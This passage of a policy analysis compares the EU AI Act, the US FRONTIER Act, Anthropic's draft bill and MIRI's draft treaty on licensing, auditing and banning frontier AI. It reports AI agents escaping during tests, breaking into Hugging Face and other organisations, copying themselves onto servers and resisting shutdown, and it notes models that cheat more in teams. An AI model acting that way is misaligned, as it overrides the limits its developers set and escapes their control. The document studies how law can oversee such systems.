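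Nobody outside the company has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. The high-risk tier is therefore much less strict than licensing. The company must prepare evidence that it complies, but it assesses its own compliance, and an authority that wants to stop the tool has to find something wrong with it.

Smuha and colleagues criticised this reliance on self-assessment in 2021. Defenders usually reply that Europe has regulated many ordinary products this way for decades, and that having outsiders examine every hiring tool would be slow and expensive. But errors in a hiring tool are harder to notice than the faults a buyer can often find in a toaster, because an employer who never meets the rejected applicants has little chance of learning that the ranking was wrong.

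The Commission's overview cites the opacity of AI decisions as a reason for the law, but the Act allows an opaque ranking tool if its provider meets the conditions. Similarly, the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems instead of banning those that act autonomously.

### Postponement and the cost of complying

Most of these steps are not yet compulsory. The omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and added the ninth ban.

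| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most disclosure rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III uses, including hiring (originally August 2026) |
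| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

In December 2026, the Dutch company cannot legally sell the version that reads emotions, and its chatbot must identify itself as AI. It can sell the ranking tool without a conformity assessment, although the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions already apply to employers.

The company may be able to wait much longer than a year. If it lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, the omnibus lets it keep selling the same tool to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. The rule spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave old and possibly biased systems unchanged.

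In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. They had a strong case on uncertainty, because a company can hardly assess itself against unpublished criteria. The Act relies on technical standards to define requirements such as adequate accuracy, and the standards were late. The European Union concedes in the omnibus that this and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected". According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft that July, although the Act had set a deadline of February.

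In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this misread their numbers. Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from nothing, which they put at €193,000 to €330,000. Maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. A company that already had such a system would pay far less, and a company with no high-risk systems would not need one. All these estimates predate the final text, so none reliably shows what companies now pay.

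Even the lower figure could be a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees. The omnibus therefore lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. A model that can write poems, rank applicants and find security flaws has no single intended use to classify. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and more than 50 other experts and organisations published a brief arguing that such models carry risks of their own and that the original developer is best placed to address them. They worried that a developer could avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer forbidding high-risk uses, leaving companies like the Dutch one to deal with flaws they had not caused and could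 not see.

Legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Dutch company could use that documentation in its own assessment. It would become the provider of a new model, under the Commission's guidelines, only if it retrained the existing one with more than a third of the original training compute.

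The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Because compute is an imperfect guide to capability, a provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. DeepSeek's V3, which falls below the threshold, could be designated this way.

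The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes these duties in more detail. A company that signs it promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria the company writes itself.

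The main weakness of the model rules, similar to that of the hiring tool's conformity assessment, is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed this out and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

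### Whether the Act could stop an uncontrollable model

None of the Act's nine bans mentions models that resist being shut down and copy themselves onto other people's servers. The ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It might apply if such a model tricked an employee into handing over a password, but not if it escaped through a software flaw. The high-risk list would not cover this behaviour either, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose, and no provider would declare escaping human control as a system's purpose.

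McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, quotes a Commission statement that lists "loss of control" among the systemic risks, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A provider that ignored this danger would break the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. But an extremely capable model would be legal if its provider had assessed the risks and reduced them adequately, so the Act contains nothing like the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want.

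The European Commission can demand documents, require access to a model, and test the model itself. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may then request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can tell the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make any promises binding.

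Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days' sales, which might not deter it much during a race to build the most powerful model. Losing access to the European market would probably do the company more harm.

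These powers amount to a veto after the fact, and the Commission has to justify using it. Withdrawal only takes a model off the EU market. That protects Europeans fairly well from users who misuse the model, but it does little to stop the model from escaping while it is still running in California.

The ninth ban covers apps made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers any other system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if its provider has not taken adequate precautions. A general image generator can therefore be illegal because of what it does, whatever its stated purpose. The EU could use the same wording to write a stricter rule for models that help people make biological weapons.

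Copying the omnibus rule on nude images would not stop anybody from training a dangerous model, because the rule restricts only sale and use and explicitly leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to make the images. The rule also counts precautions as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Inspectors can test existing filters for nude images. For a model that might escape control, even the best available precautions may not work, and the EU would have to decide whether the model should then be illegal.

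### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three organisations during tests. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

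The Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and McNeil reports that the Commission was adding another 38 staff to the Office. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

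The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that in November the Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, what they had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

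Any case must address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

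The wording seems to favour Scannell on an unreleased prototype. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing outside a laboratory to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument if one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, because its provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would then apply.

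Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation would let it act only after a model had escaped. It could fine OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in, and the fine might make other companies more careful. To prevent a first escape that nobody could reverse, the EU would need authority over training and internal testing, and the Act gives it very little. A developer must notify the Commission that a very large model is coming but does not have to wait for an answer.

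## Licensing developers, models or auditors

Lawmakers who want developers to wait for permission have to decide whether to license the company, each model, or the auditors who check them. Road traffic law has equivalents of all three. A driver needs a licence, a manufacturer needs approval for a car's design before selling the car, and in Britain a garage needs authorisation to carry out the annual inspection.

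| What needs the licence | What the authority examines | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, staff, testing procedures and past conduct | All the work that the law covers |
| The model | Test results and other evidence about that model | Training or releasing that model |
| The auditor | The auditor's methods, expertise and independence | That auditor's work, but not the developer's |

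A company licence suits a regulator that understands organisations better than neural networks. An inspector can check whether a laboratory guards its weights and whether its managers act on warnings, but a careful company can still train a dangerous model. A model licence addresses the danger more directly, but the approval may become meaningless once somebody gives the model new tools or lets it work with other agents. Vaid found in experiments that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat constantly in a team. Licensing auditors leaves the government with far fewer decisions to make, but it does not require developers to get permission for anything.

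### Early proposals

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier AI models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly once somebody steals or publishes them. They proposed setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and enforcing the standards. The enforcement options they discussed included licensing and a supervisor with the power to impose penalties.

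In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework centred on licensing. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules. Most of these conditions concern how a company works, so the framework was closer to licensing companies than to approving each model. The senators' 2025 bill would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, but would not require a licence.

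In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that regulators have relied too much on remedies after the fact, which have often come too late for vulnerable people or not at all. Under their proposal, the law would treat a high-risk AI system as unlawful until its developer showed, before deployment, that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

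The appropriateness requirement is the most demanding. The agency could refuse a licence for a hiring tool because it relies on applicants' health records, even if the company proved that the tool accurately predicts who will stay in a job. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, the company would assess its own tool.

The number of systems makes the proposal difficult to carry out. Suppose 5,000 high-risk tools need approval each year and each review takes 200 hours. An agency would need about 600 full-time reviewers, and a small company might wait months for a review. A regulator could examine a dozen frontier models much more thoroughly with the same staff. The proposal therefore seems most practical for a few uses where mistakes are especially harmful, or for a few models.

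### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading federal proposal in the United States, licenses auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July, and its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer's duties then depend on its finances over the previous three years.

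| Developer | Revenue and spending on AI development | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

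A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier, which leaves a gap for a laboratory that sells nothing. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company that followed such a plan could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents but would not need an auditor, and it would not have to publish anything until it deployed a model. Congress could close the gap by letting high spending alone move a developer up a tier.

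A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it decides on release and internal use. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The company must follow its framework once it has published it, and a breach can cost up to $1 million a day.

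Registration is only superficially like a company licence. A large developer must have a current statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

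### What the licensed auditor does

To become an IVO, an organisation must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. It can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, if it departs from its plan, or if models it has verified are found to be inadequately protected. In the last case it can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out.

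The IVO examines how a very large developer manages catastrophic risk, including risks from models used only internally. It can demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. It must send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company cannot withhold unfavorable findings. The company has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.

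The bill does not require a company to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model, and it does not directly require the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Government regulations might impose these requirements in some circumstances. Otherwise, a company could receive a bad report, publish a redacted version as the bill requires, and release the model anyway. The considerable risk of lawsuits and bad publicity might be enough to deter it.

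The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire an IVO takes effect up to a year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client, and never takes effect if no organisation qualifies. A shortage of competent reviewers would therefore delay the reviews but not the developers, who would have to wait under a model licence.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO judges whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions sufficient to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, a simple version of the test is:

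B > p × L

Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $200 billion, and the worst plausible accident would cost $10 trillion. The model passes as long as the chance of the accident is below 2%. If the company finds a use that doubles the benefits, the acceptable chance rises to 4%, although the model is no safer. The people who would suffer may not be the people who benefit, and the bill doesn't specify how the IVO should weigh one group against the other.

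The same test becomes extremely strict if the catastrophe is human extinction. When American agencies assess regulations, they value a prevented death at roughly $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so benefits of $200 billion would justify a risk of only about one in 400,000. An IVO would have to distinguish a risk that small from a 1% risk, which nobody can do for a model that might escape human control. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the company could choose between them.

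*Affirmative safety* proposes a fixed limit on risk, which would prevent a company from offsetting danger with promised profits but would not make the probability of harm easier to measure. For the worst dangers, Congress might do better to require specific evidence that an inspector can check, such as whether a model trained to sabotage its developer can get past the company's monitoring.

### Thresholds that can only rise

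The Under Secretary can issue regulations to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but cannot lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is warranted, taking account of inflation, falling costs and advances in efficiency. Inflation is a good reason to raise a dollar threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold.

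If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, in two years a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations will match one trained today at the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. The bill would not cover that model unless Congress amended it. Supporters can reply that the companies at the frontier will keep training above the threshold, and that a regulator able to lower it might gradually extend the law to universities and start-ups. That concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it by letting the regulator lower the threshold only for models with specified dangerous abilities.

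### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop a model in an emergency. The June discussion draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, so this is a substantial addition. The procedure runs as follows:

1. If an IVO finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
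2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
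4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding on each occasion.

The government could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before having to renew the order. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order through distillation.

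The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk must also be "present or impending". That may exclude the situation that most worries supporters of a ban, in which a company is about to train a much more capable model and nobody knows whether it will be dangerous. The model might already exist by the time the Secretary could show that the danger was impending.

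The bill might still have helped with the Hugging Face break-in. It requires a developer to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one has happened. The bill does not define the term, but if it covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report them to the government by about 30 June. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the Secretary would have needed evidence that the agents might soon cause a billion dollars of damage.

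The Secretary isn't legally required to act on a referral, even if an IVO reports that a model is about to cause a disaster.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluations, but it would not license the evaluators. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

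The two bills also differ in how the government would stop a model. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department could not issue an order itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

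Both bills would make the government prove its case. The FRONTIER Act would make the company stop running the model while it contests the order, but Anthropic's draft would let the company keep running it until the court ruled. A few weeks' delay might not matter if a model had a flaw in its filters, but it would matter a great deal if the model were copying itself onto other servers.

The draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model. But Hashim praises its rules on company security and containment failures, and its coverage of the risks of automating AI research.

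Critics were particularly angry because Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most committed to safety. Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, replied that the company had translated its existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed". Cimino conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz objected that by circulating a bill, a company signals what it is willing to accept.

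Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later went further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft, and thought his staff had gone beyond their task and made the section on state laws too broad. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. But the position in his November essay is considerably stronger than the draft, since it would let the government hold back a dangerous model and would put evaluators inside the company. Congress will learn which version Anthropic prefers when the company has to lobby for or against a particular bill.

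### The state laws at stake

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers without requiring a licence, and both federal bills would override much of this regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the law protects employees who reveal catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits.

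The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Trahan's office published names all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could argue that an obligation it enacted in 2025 is not new, so Congress should clarify the wording. California's whistleblower protection might survive, since it is not clearly a rule about any of these subjects. That would be fortunate, because the federal bill has no such protection.

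The bill also prevents states from requiring a developer to get "approval as a condition of" training or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not introduce its own licence for frontier models. Yet the bill does not clearly prevent a state from banning them, because a ban requires no disclosure, audit, report or approval. The sponsors probably did not intend to let states ban models but not license them, and a court might interpret the bill differently. Anthropic's draft is stricter. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

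As written, the FRONTIER Act would strengthen the rules in most states. It would add licensed auditors and emergency orders that no state has, and give developers much less time to report incidents than California does. But it would prevent states from responding if the federal rules proved too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, whereas the July bill sets no end date.

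Amodei now opposes a broad override. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they comply with the regulations. A time limit like the one in the June draft would be a workable compromise, since companies would have one set of rules for a few years and Congress would have a reason to update them.

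Congress has not passed any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had left House committees had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled as of 30 November (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which may favour stricter versions.

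### Large companies and the price of compliance

Opponents of licensing often warn that big companies will use it to keep out competitors, which is a real danger if the threshold is low. Suppose an application costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That adds more than a third to the cost of a $14 million training run, roughly the price of 10²⁵ operations on the earlier assumptions, but only half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run. According to EconoTimes, the technology investor David Sacks has similarly complained that safeguards for advanced AI could weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers.

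The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by reserving audits for companies that have spent at least $1 billion. A model licence could do the same. It would miss fewer dangerous small models if its threshold combined compute with tests for particular abilities.

Large companies can also gain from a law that requires too little of them. Anthropic's draft is the clearest recent case of a leading developer writing rules for its own industry. Its critics mainly complained that it would make dangerous models hard to stop, not that it would ruin small competitors. Karpf thinks regulation should change the incentives in an "outright race to win market share", and a company in that race has obvious reasons to prefer weak rules. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules, and it applies to audits and voluntary standards at least as much as to licences.

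### Auditors who depend on their clients

The best evidence on auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when true levels were well above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

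Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model might escape control, so an AI auditor would have even more room to give a client the benefit of the doubt. The FRONTIER Act includes part of the Gujarat remedy. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and an IVO that verifies unsafe models can lose its licence. But each developer still chooses its IVO, and only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as very large, so losing one client could ruin an auditor.

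The bill also removes one reason for auditors to be careful. An accountant who misses a fraud can face enormous lawsuits, but an IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters might say that no insurer would cover an auditor against such losses, and that nobody would do the job without immunity. If so, Congress has a stronger reason to copy the rest of the Gujarat design, with the Under Secretary assigning the auditors and paying them from fees on developers.

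### Expertise and the power to block

A regulator such as the EU's small AI Office needs people who understand frontier models, but companies can pay those people far more. Licensing auditors reduces the regulator's technical work because private organisations assess the models, and one approved plan can serve for many assessments. The regulator still needs expertise, because before granting a licence the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and judging a method for testing models takes much the same knowledge as testing them. Reusing a plan also means that any flaw in its method will affect every assessment that relies on it.

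An official could misuse the power to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, a 45-day suspension of its main product would cost about $6 billion, enough to punish the company for an unrelated political dispute. Hashim suspects that Anthropic wrote its draft with this danger in mind, after becoming a target of the Trump administration.

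The bill has some protections against abusive orders. The Secretary must notify Congress of every order within three days, publish final orders and say what the company has to do to get them lifted. No other federal official, including the president, may use any other process to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. These rules do much less to stop an administration from protecting a friendly company by ignoring an auditor's warning.

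Anthropic's proposal to require a court order in advance would protect companies but leave the public at risk if the danger is imminent. Congress could instead let an order take effect at once but have a judge examine the evidence within two weeks. Federal courts already follow a similar timetable, since a restraining order they issue without notice to the other side normally expires after 14 days. To deal with favouritism, Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and explain any decision not to act.

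### The cost of waiting

Licensing models would delay every release, including those of safe models. If a company finishes a new model every four months and each review takes eight months, two newer models will be waiting by the time the regulator approves the first. The delay could also make AI less safe. If every change needed fresh approval, a company that found a flaw in an approved model couldn't fix it until the regulator approved the change.

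Regulators could reduce the delay by approving security fixes automatically and reserving full reviews for large increases in capability. They could also start examining a model during training instead of waiting until it is finished. But people who want to slow AI down regard some delay as a benefit, so audits that delay nothing would not achieve what they want. The FRONTIER Act causes almost no delay unless somebody detects an emergency, so it is less burdensome than a model licence but gives much weaker protection against a danger that nobody detects in time.

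### Three systems under four regimes

The table compares how four laws would treat three new systems. The first is an open-weight language model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The second is an agent that can hack and speed up AI research, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations by a very large developer. The third is a small neural network, trained with about 10²⁰ operations, that ranks job applicants in a way nobody can follow. The entries show what would happen if the American bills and MIRI's draft treaty were in force as written and the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems had taken effect.

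The hiring tool is the system most likely to treat an identifiable person unfairly, and only the EU has specific rules for it. The regimes differ most on the open-weight model, which the FRONTIER Act does not cover and the treaty would forbid anyone to train.

| System | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, 5 × 10²⁴ operations | Legal, with a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; the Commission could add duties if it finds systemic risk | Not covered | Below the pause threshold; banned if it has a precursor trait, such as the ability to hack | Training banned, because it exceeds 10²⁴ operations |
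| Frontier agent, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Legal, if the developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces systemic risks; the Commission can restrict it later | Legal without prior approval; a licensed IVO reviews the developer at least every six months, and the Secretary can suspend the model in an emergency | Banned because of its precursor traits, so no charter is available | Training banned |
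| Opaque hiring tool, 10²⁰ operations | High-risk; legal after the provider's own assessment, if employers can interpret its output | Not covered; states can still regulate how employers use it | Not covered, unless it has a precursor trait | Not covered, because it is too small |

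## Enforcing a prohibition at home and abroad

A ban on superintelligence works only if someone can detect violations. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 explains in more detail than any rival proposal how governments might do that, even if they do not trust one another. Scher and colleagues offer it as a starting point for negotiators, describe its numbers as guesses, and accept that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

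### What the draft treaty forbids

The rules depend mainly on the size of a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and can monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

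The middle band is a licensing system within a ban. A developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and could use only approved techniques. A technical body set up by the treaty could pause a run that produced worrying behaviour, and could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the limits. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the model could do.

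The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the limit. Companies could keep running these models but could not train new ones like them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Nobody knows how much training is dangerous, so the draft sets the limit well below the present frontier.

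### Finding the chips

Inspectors would look for chips, because large training runs need thousands of them. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Owners would keep their chips, and if the authorities moved a small cluster to a larger site, its owner could still use it remotely.

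The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic. The table uses the same figure to compare the treaty's limit with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. The last column shows when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

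| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The largest sites are easy to find. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a big data centre. For smaller clusters, the authorities would need sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect and offer asylum. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their treaty text gives countries 120 days to register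 every cluster above the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the expected difficulty of finding the smallest ones.

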